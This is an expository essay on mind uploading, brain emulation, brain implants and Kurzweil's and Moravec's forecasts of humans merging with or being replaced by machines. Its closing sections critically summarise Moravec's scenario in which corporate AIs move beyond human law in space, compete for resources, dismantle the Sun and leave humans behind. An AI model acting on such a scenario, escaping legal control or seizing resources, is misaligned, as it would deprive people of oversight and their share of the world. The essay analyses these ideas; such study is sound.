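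The American philosopher Robert Nozick avoided this result with his closest-continuer theory, which he published in 1981. Under this theory, a later person is you if they continue you more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. If your body survives the scan, you stay in your body, because it continues you more closely than the computer does. If the scan destroys your body, you become the program. If two copies are equally good, neither is you.

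Nozick's theory matches many people's reactions, but it makes your survival depend on things that have nothing to do with you. Suppose a program wakes up believing it is you, and the theory implies that it is right. If a technician had secretly kept your old brain alive in the next room, the program would have been wrong, even though the program itself would have been the same. Olson adds that someone who thinks people can survive without their bodies has no obvious reason to care about the body only when there is a rival candidate for being that person.

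### Parfit and what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that whether a copy would be you was the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagines a teletransporter that destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. It works well for years. Then he tries a new model that doesn't destroy his body, and he talks to his replica over a video link. He learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within a few days. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book, but most people feel this is little consolation.

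Parfit thought being replaced by a copy should be nearly as good as ordinary survival. His main argument starts from the fact that people can live with one hemisphere of the brain. Suppose surgeons destroy half of your brain and successfully transplant the other half into a new body. Many people would say that you survive. Now suppose they save both halves, in two bodies. You can't be both people, since they are different people, and there is no reason to say you are one rather than the other, so strictly speaking you no longer exist. But your relation to each person is as good as it was when only one half survived. Parfit asks how saving both halves could be a failure if saving one was a success.

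Derek Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity. This relation includes memories, intentions and character, and you can have it to more than one future person. In a 2015 paper, Michael Cerullo goes further and argues that the stream of consciousness itself branches, so that both the brain and the upload continue it. To argue this, he has to give up the assumption that a person can continue in only one place at a time.

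Parfit's view is the best available defence of uploading, because it explains how duplicates can be a problem for identity without being a disaster for the person. But it leaves ordinary problems unsolved, such as who keeps the house and the friends if Dave's brain survives the scan. Chalmers notes that it is natural to think the biological Dave does. That is hard to justify if the upload has an equally good claim to what mattered in Dave's earlier life. The argument also works best for a transplanted hemisphere, which is a large piece of the original person. Someone can accept that case and still deny that a file on a computer is similar enough.

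### Are we animals?

Olson thinks the branching problem is a symptom of a deeper one. In his view, people are material things, and you can't move a material thing by sending information about it. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph. A material thing can change all its parts over time, but it has to keep some of them at each stage. An all-at-once upload transfers none of your matter, so you stay behind.

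His own view, animalism, is that each of us is a biological organism. The animal you see in the mirror has your size, weight and temperature, and it behaves exactly as you do. That animal was once a microscopic embryo, something no computer has ever been. Scanning may leave an animal unharmed or kill it, but it doesn't turn the animal into data. The same is true of a brain, if you think you are your brain rather than the whole animal.

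Brain transplants are the usual objection to animalism. Most people think that if surgeons put your cerebrum, the part of the brain most involved in thought, into another body, you would go with it. The animal you left behind could go on breathing without it. Olson accepts elsewhere that you would stay with the animal. That is hard to believe, but the objection doesn't help Moravec much. The transplanted cerebrum is living tissue, so someone can reject animalism and still require material continuity.

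The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raise a related objection. During an upload, there may be a time when the brain is gone and the program hasn't started, and they argue that material things can't have such gaps in their existence. Olson agrees that uploading is impossible but says he can't understand their argument. A watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together seems to be the same watch, even if there was no watch in between. This example counts against the objection about gaps but doesn't answer Olson's, because the watch gets its own parts back.

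The views give different answers depending on what the scan does:

| View | Scan destroys the original, one copy | Scan spares the original, one copy | Scan destroys the original, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a person is a pattern | You are the copy | Both are you until they diverge | Both are you until they diverge |
| Nozick: closest continuer | You are the copy | You are the original | Neither is you |
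| Parfit: identity is not what matters | The copy has what matters | Both have what matters | Both have what matters |
| Cerullo: consciousness branches | You continue as the copy | You continue as both | You continue as both |
| Olson: a person is an animal | You die | You are the original | You die |

### Slow uploading and fast uploading

Chalmers gives two arguments that seem equally natural and lead to opposite conclusions. The first starts with a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact, so that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave:

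1. If the scan spares the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan spares the brain, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So Dave does not survive destructive uploading as DigiDave.

The second argument starts with gradual uploading. Suppose that each month for 100 months, surgeons replace another 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job. It seems wrong to say that Dave dies in any particular month. If he is the same person after each step as before it, then he is the same person at the end, because identity is transitive. If someone objects that one of the steps killed him, the steps can be made smaller until the objector has to claim that replacing a single neuron did.

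Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours or minutes. The limiting case is replacing the whole brain at once. This is the destructive upload from the first argument, and Dave now seems to survive it.

The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the first is Parfit's, that the scan splits Dave and both successors have what matters in survival. He thinks the best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages matter. Most people say a ship is still the same ship after workers replace its planks over several years, but a duplicate built from new timber is a new ship even if every plank matches. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards thinking the same about destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate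 before trying it.

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, use a chain of intermediate cases to argue that if either method preserves identity, both do. Their opponents grant that both methods would produce exactly the same brain and psychological continuation, but say that only gradual replacement preserves the person.

Gradual replacement may differ from scanning and copying, however, because each new part works alongside the old ones for a while, and together they produce a single stream of thought. A scanned original and its copy never share a thought. This difference disappears if the replacement is fast enough. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so if surgeons swapped the parts within a microsecond, old and new would have no time to interact. As the time taken shrank from several years to a millisecond, survival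 would become more and more doubtful, with no sharp line. Most gradual changes have vague boundaries, and it would be surprising if survival ended at a precise speed, though Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival could come in degrees.

Moravec's operation is gradual, which makes it one of the safer kinds of uploading on Chalmers's account. Moravec himself thinks gradualness matters little. He offers "the squeamish" a scan that makes a new body while they wait, and dismisses the fear that the real person would still be in the old body.

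Moravec also suggests a method that wouldn't require a detailed brain scan. A computer worn like a pair of glasses would watch you for most of your life, learn to predict everything you do and take over in a robot body when you die. Chalmers similarly considers reconstructing people from videos, writings and other people's memories. A mimic that worked entirely differently inside would preserve the pattern of your behaviour but not of your thinking. Moravec doesn't say which of these patterns is you, so "preserving the pattern" could describe anything from a molecular copy to a very good impersonation.

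### What philosophers think and what uploads would say

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, asked philosophers whether a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain. About 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", and 28 per cent "survival". The others gave a different answer or none. Opinion on the teletransporter was more evenly split, with 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival.

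Doubts about consciousness probably explain part of the difference. A teletransporter produces a living human, whereas some philosophers doubt that an emulation would feel anything. The question also left open whether the replacement was gradual, a detail that matters a lot to Chalmers and might have changed other people's answers.

Philosophers' views on whether a person would survive being copied vary with their theory of identity. Chalmers reports figures from a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which asked about the teletransporter but not about uploading. Among those who thought that identity depends on psychology, 67 per cent said that people would survive the teletransporter and 22 per cent said they would die. Among those who thought it depends on biology, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent chose death. The results show that Kurzweil and Moravec rely on a premise that philosophers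 dispute, though they don't show who is right.

Experience with uploading wouldn't settle the matter either. In his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), Broderick says that people who believe they will survive uploading will pay for it as soon as it is available. Their uploads will share their memories and outlook, so they are unlikely to regret it and would all recommend it. If the process had killed the original people, they couldn't report it, and their copies would still say it had gone well.

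### When the pattern keeps changing

If the patient survives the operation, a month will feel like more than eighty years at the thousandfold speed Moravec expects them to choose. They will have time to read a whole book on etiquette during an awkward silence. They will also be extremely bored. In *After Life*, Moravec says that boredom is one of the first things they will want to change in their program, so that they can work happily on long problems with "sidetracks upon sidetracks". They will then need more memory to keep track of their thoughts.

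The next step is to exchange memories. Copies of one person could pool their experiences, each labelled with the body it happened to, and different people could do the same. No individual could store everything civilisation knows, so people would have a strong incentive to swap their own skills for better ones. Moravec expects "larger, communal egos" to replace separate people, and eventually "transient individuals", temporary combinations from a common pool of memories and traits. He compares this to sexual reproduction, which also breaks up one combination to make the next. He thinks death would matter less, because a recently dissolved person could be put back together from the pool.

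It is hard to see how pattern identity could count this as survival. Moravec says that "I am not peanut butter" is a different message from "I am not jelly", because the change is significant. Replacing a person's memories, skills and tolerance for boredom is a larger change. Filiss, in *Uploading*, an essay hostile to the idea, quotes a 1993 article in which Moravec says that the resulting bodiless mind could not "be considered any longer human". Filiss adds, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." That doesn't follow, because a person might stop being human without ceasing to exist, but Moravec does need to explain what part of the person has lasted.

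He could appeal to the chain of small changes. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete overhaul of their minds through enhancement if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. But this leaves out Parfit's distinction between continuity and connectedness. If you replaced a tenth of your remaining original memories every year, you would have about 12 per cent of them after 20 years and about half of 1 per cent after 50. Each year overlaps heavily with the one before, so the chain is continuous, but there are hardly any direct connections between its ends. Parfit thought these connections are a large part of what matters, so you would have less and less reason to care about the later person as your own future. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would go through the first 50 subjective years in about 18 days.

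Schneider thinks the danger applies to enhancement in general, including the kind Kurzweil recommends. In a passage that Fortune reprinted in November 2026, she warns that "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you", and that people might end their lives this way without knowing it. But children also change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks a child has died when an adult appears, so Schneider would have to say why enhancement is different. She could answer that the changes of growing up eventually slow down, whereas Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a mind to keep doubling in power. In that case, the risk would depend on how much people changed, and they could stop after a modest improvement unless competition forced them to continue.

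Kurzweil answers, in the same issue, that "we expand how we think" and that this is the definition of humans. Humanity has expanded how it thinks for thousands of years, and nearly everyone who took part has died, so his definition could be true of the species without helping a particular person.

Moravec accepts a conclusion like this. He argues that competition will force immortals to change in directions they did not choose, and that in the very long run "the ancestral individual is always doomed". He also says it ultimately makes no difference whether our machines carry on alone or with copies of us among them, since the universe will shape both into the same thing. On his own account, the operation can only postpone the patient's disappearance. The delay may be worth having, since people already go to a lot of trouble for a few extra years, but it is much less than the immortality that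 backups and spare bodies seemed to offer.

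## Merging with machines, and how far the technology has come

People could join the machines by copying a brain into a computer, as Moravec's robot surgeon does, or by connecting a living brain to computers and letting the artificial part grow, which is Kurzweil's merger. By late 2026 nobody had faithfully copied the brain of any animal, even a worm. Doctors had connected living brains to computers, mostly to help people with paralysis, but the connections carried far less information than Kurzweil has in mind.

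### The steps in copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The usual plan has five steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope.
3. Use software to trace every neuron through thousands of slices, and have people correct the mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.
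4. Write equations for how each neuron and synapse responds.
5. Run the equations on a computer, with a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Preservation may be the most advanced step for large brains. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig's brain with its synapses intact. But slicing destroys the brain, so researchers who want to check the model against the brain's activity have to record that activity beforehand. Moravec's surgeon avoids this problem by measuring each layer while it is still working.

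Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which does so for the same internal reasons. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. Moravec's computer in a pair of glasses, which learns to predict everything its wearer does, would be a simulation in this sense, however good its predictions were.

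### Why a wiring map is not enough

A connectome shows which neurons touch and at how many points. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, lists some of what a connectome leaves out: the strength of the signal at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, and the effects of chemicals such as octopamine, which alters the activity of many neurons at once.

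A simple model of a neuron shows why such details matter. An input current I pushes the neuron's voltage up, while some of the charge leaks away:

τ × dV/dt = −V + R × I

V is the voltage above its resting level, τ sets how fast V changes, and R is the electrical resistance of the cell's membrane. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to zero. Under a steady input I, V rises towards R × I, so the neuron fires only if R × I is above the threshold. If R × I is 12 millivolts, a neuron with a threshold of 10 millivolts will fire repeatedly and one with a threshold of 15 will never fire, even if both have the same place in the wiring map.

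In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain made of neurons like these. They based each connection's strength on its number of synapses, and used software to predict from the images whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. They gave every neuron the same threshold, resistance and time constant, because nobody can measure these for each cell.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to a motor neuron called MN9, which extends the fly's proboscis. A real fly makes this movement when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which cells along this route would trigger the movement by themselves. The researchers tested these predictions by using light to activate cells in living flies, and found that some were right and others wrong. Wiring alone therefore seems to reveal quite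 a lot about short routes from a sense to a muscle.

Research on the worm *C. elegans* gives reason not to expect too much more. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a later experiment that measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes that the anatomy suggested, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their synapses. The OpenWorm project has been building a simulated worm since 2011. Its worm can crawl, but learning and finding its way by smell or temperature are still goals.

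The 1986 diagram also combined parts of five worms, so it wasn't a map of any one of them. This matters little for studying worms in general, but it would be a serious defect in a copy of a person.

### From worms to people

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Complete | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
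| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Small samples in hospital patients |

The MICrONS project's 2025 map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It has slightly fewer neurons than a fly's whole brain but about ten times as many synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

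Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that we would be able to map all the relevant features of the human brain by the third decade of the century. That decade ends in 2030, and maps so far cover less than a millionth of one human brain.

However, costs are falling as Kurzweil would expect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 estimate that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and need $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking alone. The article suggests it could now take about five years and $100 million. Researchers can expand brain tissue to twenty times its size so that light microscopes can show the connections, and they can label neurons in distinct colours to make them easier to trace. Automatic tracing has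 also improved.

Mapping a human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data as mapping a mouse brain. At the same cost per unit of data, it would cost $200 billion to $280 billion. The price may well keep falling. The Asimov Press essay predicts that a human brain will run on a computer, "likely in the next few decades".

The harder problem is that nobody can record the activity of most neurons in a large brain, and physical limits may always prevent it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, to find rules for inferring activity from structure. Researchers could then apply those rules to maps of human brains. The plan is sensible, but nobody has yet worked out such rules even for the worm.

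### The virtual fly

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, cleaned itself and ate, next to an animation of a flickering brain. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company then described its method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). Its program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

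1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, switch on the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model.
2. The model calculates how activity spreads through its 140,000 or so neurons.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. The virtual body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses.

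Eon used separate controllers, already trained to imitate how flies move, to work out how to move the legs, rather than using the brain model. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into steps. Eon simulated none of them. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the whole brain model with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk, which would produce much the same video.

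Eon was fairly open about this in its technical account. It called the visual activity in its brain model "decorative" because it barely affected the fly's behaviour, and said that hunger, learning and hormones were largely missing. It also warned against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover an animal's behaviour. Andregg later argued that uploading comes in levels. That seems reasonable, but by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before anyone gave it a body.

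People who want brain emulation to succeed were among the critics. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a pre-programmed body can make even random signals look like behaviour. The foundation would instead test whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and whether the model has an individual fly's memories. An emulation that failed these tests could be a useful model of flies in general, but not a copy of a particular fly.

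Researchers at the University of Washington made a similar point with a deliberately absurd model. For *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained the links between them until the fly walked. The Transmitter reports that Eon had earlier approached two of the researchers, Brunton and John Tuthill, about collaborating.

The journal's reviewers agreed that Eon's claim deserved a challenge, but they criticised the experiment. The researchers had not tried a randomly connected network in place of the worm's, so they could not show that the worm's wiring made no difference. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and their neurons might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. Eon also chose its links by hand instead of training them, so the two methods differed. Even so, the sphinx is a good reason not to treat lifelike movement as evidence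 of a lifelike brain.

One reviewer added that the same caution applies to any model with many trained parameters. For example, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into the walking controller. This gives the wiring a larger role in control, but training can still compensate for incorrect biological details.

In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games, and one fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, responded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly's creator had overtrained it on one track, and it made little use of what it saw. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a November preprint, is subtitled "reflexes survive engineered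 actuators, coordination needs stand-ins". This fits the earlier results, where wiring predicted simple reactions better than sustained behaviour.

### Nanobots and implants

Kurzweil's merger would leave the brain in place. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that by around 2030, billions of robots no bigger than blood cells would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries. They would detect when nearby neurons fired, and could also trigger or prevent firing. They would communicate by radio with one another and with computers outside the body.

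To create virtual reality, the robots would block signals from the eyes, ears and skin and replace them with artificial ones. They would also intercept commands to the muscles, so that you moved your virtual limbs instead of your real ones. To expand your mind, they would create new connections between neurons and link them to artificial networks. Kurzweil expected this to increase human memory a trillionfold.

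Kurzweil preferred nanobots to implants because people could swallow them or have them injected, and later direct them to leave the body. Nanobots could also work in billions of places at once, whereas a surgeon can put an implant in only a few.

Nobody has built such a robot. Kurzweil cited transistors from the Max Planck Institute that could detect or trigger the firing of a nearby neuron as evidence that a robot could communicate with neurons. But the neurons in that kind of experiment lie directly on a chip, while a capillary wall would separate the robot from the neurons. The number of robots is also a problem, because the brain has about 10^14 synapses, so a billion robots would have to deal with 100,000 each.

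Existing implants are much cruder. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which have about two dozen electrodes at most. Devices that read signals from the brain are newer and much rarer:

- Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. It implanted the first device in a patient in January 2024, and two years later said that 21 people had enrolled in its trials.
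- Synchron's device has only 16 electrodes, but doctors insert it through a blood vessel without opening the skull. In this respect it is the closest thing to Kurzweil's proposal, although the vessel it ends up in is roughly a thousand times wider than a capillary.
- Researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that 256 electrodes allowed a man with motor neurone disease to communicate at about 32 words a minute, with about 97 per cent of the words correct.

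Neuralink says its electrodes produce about 200 million bits of data a second, of which the implant can transmit about 1 million. Its first patient used the signals to control a cursor at 8 bits a second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. This is a great improvement for someone who can't move their hands, but it would offer no benefit to someone who can already use a mouse.

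Better electrodes might not raise that figure much. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people's senses take in about a billion bits a second, but their behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about 10. If they are right, a healthy person would gain little from giving a computer instructions faster. For a larger gain, the computer would have to take part in the thinking itself, as Kurzweil intends, and no implant does this yet.

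Exponential growth will not help much in the near future either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has increased about a hundredfold since 2008, which means it has doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, going from 1,024 electrodes to one for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 27 doublings, or nearly 70 years. Much of the progress has come from imaging methods used on animals, so implants for people may improve more slowly.

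Kurzweil could correctly reply that nanobots are a different method and needn't follow the trend for electrodes, but then he can't use that trend to predict when nanobots will arrive. According to Fortune, he now advises Subsense, a brain-interface company. Subsense hopes to use nanoparticles instead of surgery, but nanoparticles are far simpler than robots that can compute, communicate and leave on command.

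### How fast the biological share shrinks

Suppose that the technology works, and that the artificial part of a person's mind keeps growing while the biological part stays fixed, as Kurzweil expects. Let B be the capacity of the biological part and M the initial capacity of the artificial part, which doubles every T years. After t years, the biological share of the total is:

B / (B + M × 2^(t/T))

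If the two parts start out equal, the share falls as follows:

| Years since the parts were equal | Biological share, doubling every year | Biological share, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 0.003% |

Starting with a smaller artificial part only delays the process. A part with a thousandth of the brain's capacity needs ten doublings to match the brain, and then the table applies. A person is therefore a real mixture for only a short period. For the biological share to fall from 90 per cent to 10, the ratio of artificial to biological capacity has to rise from 1/9 to 9. This takes 6.3 doublings, or about six years at one doubling a year and 13 years at one every two years.

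Kurzweil's own forecasts imply an even more extreme result. In 2001 he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of 10 billion human brains in 2049. If someone spent $1,000 on extra capacity that year, only about one ten-billionth of their total computing power would be biological. Computing has fallen behind his forecast, but a delay of a decade or two would not change this result.

The part of a merged mind with the most capacity wouldn't necessarily control the rest. A phone can do more sums in a second than its owner could do in a lifetime, but the owner still decides whom to call. The biological part might keep control in the same way, by setting goals and leaving the work to the machine.

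Relying on the biological brain would slow a merged mind down. Suppose the biological brain does 1 per cent of the steps in a piece of thinking, and the rest of the mind has to wait for it. Even if the other 99 per cent took no time, the merged mind would think only 100 times as fast as an ordinary person. Kurzweil says that electronic circuits are already more than ten million times faster than neurons, so a wholly artificial rival could be far quicker. The merged mind could speed up by consulting its biological part less often, but that part would then have less control. People who hope merging will let them keep up with machines while staying in charge may have to choose between the two.

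### Merger or replacement?

Moravec reached a similar conclusion about other ways of improving humans. In *After Life*, he says that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because it would still be made of protein and think with slow neurons. He also considers moving a human brain into a robot body, but objects that it would keep "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". His reasoning also applies to implants, though he wasn't writing about them. If the biological part is what limits a person, the best merged mind will be the one that uses it least. Moravec proposes moving the mind out of the brain altogether, which would require a kind of copying that nobody can yet do even for a fly.

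Kurzweil accepts that artificial thinking will dominate, but argues that it "should still be considered human" because it comes entirely from a civilisation of humans and their machines. He adds that the merger joins methods of thinking as well as materials, since engineers will base the artificial part partly on what they learn from the brain. He made much the same point about AI in Fortune in November 2026: "It did not come from Mars. We created that."

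This reply would also apply to Moravec's robots, which would come from human civilisation even if nobody ever connected one to a brain. If that origin is enough to make a machine human, people don't need to merge with machines for the future to be human. Otherwise, Kurzweil has to explain why attaching a machine to a brain would help make it human when the brain ends up doing only a billionth of the thinking.

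He could point out that merger might allow individual people to survive the change, though whether they would survive so much enhancement is disputed. Merger also gives them some choice. They could try a small enhancement, stop there, or order the nanobots to leave. People whom robots overtake would have no such options, which is an important difference in the early years.

Removing the nanobots becomes less attractive over time. If the artificial part of a mind had doubled ten times since it equalled the biological part, removing it would take away 99.9 per cent of the person's mental capacity, including any memories and skills stored outside the brain. Few people would agree to that, and someone who did might be unable to understand their own recent life. The early choices would matter most, because they could shape what the artificial part came to value. In the long run, though, machines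 would do almost all the thinking, as they would if they had replaced us.

Merger also has to come early enough to prevent machines from surpassing people. Even on Kurzweil's current dates, human-level AI arrives before the nanobots. AI might then help design the nanobots, and progress could be much faster than the history of electrodes suggests. But to catch up, people would by then depend on machines that had already overtaken them.

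## Moravec's case that robots will replace us

Moravec doesn't think it will matter much in the long run whether people merge with machines, because he expects competition to favour the machines either way. He bases this argument on the history of evolution, then describes an economy in which it could happen.

### Why evolution favours machines

Moravec estimates that human DNA holds about a billion bits of information, which natural selection took about three billion years to accumulate. Through culture, people now rediscover in years techniques that took millions of years to evolve biologically. Culture still depends on people, but they store more and more of it in libraries and computers. According to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* *Mind Children*, he expects machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and calls this a "new genetic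 takeover". The phrase comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first genes were clay crystals and that DNA at first aided them and later replaced them.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Culture now changes much faster than genes do.
2. Machines will be able to carry on culture, including their own construction, without people.
3. Machines will then improve much faster than people can.
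4. Competition favours whatever improves fastest.
5. So machines will take over the work, and eventually the future.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, and the next two are forecasts about technology. The fourth is harder to assess, and it doesn't obviously lead to the whole conclusion. Moravec says our DNA will be "out of a job", but people could lose their jobs without losing control. Horses lost most of their work to engines in the twentieth century, and their numbers collapsed because their owners stopped breeding them. Unlike horses, people own farms and vote, so Moravec needs to explain how they could lose their power as well as their work.

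### From the factory to a long retirement

In Moravec's scenario, robots first replace people in factories, warehouses and offices, then become cheap enough for homes. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expects the early ones to have "the personality of a washing machine". After three more generations, a robot could accept an instruction as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". The first dates predicted for these generations have already been missed.

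Companies then need fewer and fewer employees. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, points out that people who sell services, such as musicians and hairdressers, depend on customers who earn wages in industries like farming and manufacturing. If robots do those jobs, the wages stop, and robots don't buy services. In the extreme case, warehouses fill up with goods that nobody can afford.

Owners would still have money, as feudal landlords did, and could pay everyone else for services. Moravec doubts that a majority with free time and the vote would tolerate this for long. He mentions a proposal by James Albus, a government automation researcher, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec himself would tax the robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He calls this the "long, comfortable retirement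 of the entire original-model human race".

Moravec expects people to enjoy having so much free time, because hunter-gatherers in a good climate also had a lot of it. His modern examples are Switzerland and the oil kingdoms of the Gulf, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do. According to The Futurist (1999), he also wondered whether people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

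Voters would control the companies partly through taxes and fines, and partly through the companies' own software. Powerful reasoning programs would make a company's plans, but much simpler modules would set its goals. Legislators could write corporate law into these modules, so that the company would have no motive to cheat. Other clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any company that broke the law, and make any company that grew too large split up. Anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up their legal status as a human, accept a severance payment and leave Earth.

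### Superintelligent wildlife

This control breaks down in space. Taxes on large or dangerous plants drive companies to move their research to asteroids, where room and energy are cheap. Each space division keeps designing products for customers on Earth as long as its parent company survives. If the parent goes bankrupt, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", Moravec says in a 1995 *Wired* interview included in Elon University's collection of old predictions.

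Moravec calls both the orphaned divisions and the people who have left Earth "Exes". No human law binds them in practice. They redesign themselves and trade inventions, and if one falls behind, its neighbours may absorb its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Even superintelligent planning doesn't free them from natural selection, because they have to predict the behaviour of beings as complicated as themselves, and those that make too many mistakes die out.

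### Pigs in cyberspace

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, describes where this growth leads. As free territory runs out, competitors have to make better use of what they already hold, so they turn more and more matter into computers. He estimates how many minds would fit:

- A human mind takes up less than 10^15 bits.
- With a simulated body and surroundings, it takes up 10^18 bits.
- A city of a million such people takes up 10^24 bits.
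- The solar system has about 10^56 atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, it could hold 10^54 bits, or 10^30 cities.

Most of those atoms are in the Sun, so the builders would have to take it apart. Moravec then calculates that the visible universe has room for 10^51 cities, although his figures give 10^52.

Moravec argues that uploaded humans would do badly in cyberspace mainly because they would need a simulated body. People in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so he assumes that a human mind needs the illusion of a body to stay sane. A chess program doesn't, because it works directly with positions and moves. He compares the uploaded human to someone plodding along in a deep-diving suit among "acrobatic dolphins". Minds in his cyberspace trade their work for memory and processing time, and those that can't earn enough of either shrink, disappear or merge with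 others. By his figures, an uploaded accountant would need a thousand times as much memory as an equally good artificial one.

A few humans might make a living from human-flavoured art. The rest would have a strong incentive to change:

1. They drop the simulated body and keep only the sensations they actually notice.
2. They are still slower than minds that handle data directly, so they buy programs from the AIs to replace some of their own ways of thinking.
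3. They keep replacing parts until no trace of a body is left in how they think.

Moravec says that by then they are no longer human in any sense. But the argument applies only to people who have to earn a living. Someone who owned enough of cyberspace could go on wearing the diving suit.

The human owner's share of all property would still shrink. Suppose all property earns the same return, but living in a simulated body uses up enough of the owner's return that this share falls by 2 per cent a year. After a century, the owner has 13 per cent of the original share, and after a thousand years less than two billionths. The owner could still be much richer than at the start if the economy grew quickly and nobody took the property away.

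The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, a millionth of Moravec's total for the solar system. The Exes would lose very little by leaving it to humans, but by his arithmetic it could hold 10^24 cities. Mild generosity would be enough for them to leave the Earth alone, but they would use it if they were competing for every atom.

### Bringing back the ancestors

Moravec thinks these minds might occasionally take an interest in the human past, much as a biologist looks at one particular bacterium. They could remember people in such detail that the remembered people would be alive. Leithauser (1989) quotes an earlier version of the idea in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*. In that version, a computer made from a neutron star simulates the Earth's surface atom by atom, and visitors can enter the simulation or bring people out of it.

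The simulator generates different pasts by making different random choices. Many of these pasts would fit the surviving records, so the simulator could produce people who might have lived without showing which of them did. On Moravec's view of identity, an exact match for someone who had lived would be that person, but nobody could tell which one it was.

Moravec adds that our present is "almost certainly" a simulation. If history happens physically once and simulators replay it N times, only one in N + 1 of the people having these experiences lives in the original. Bostrom published a more careful argument of this kind in 2003. Moravec's reasoning assumes that simulated people are conscious and that our successors would run many such replays. His conclusion also undermines his evidence for it. He expects powerful computers because of trends in this world, but if this world is a simulation,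 those trends are weak evidence of what anyone could build outside it.

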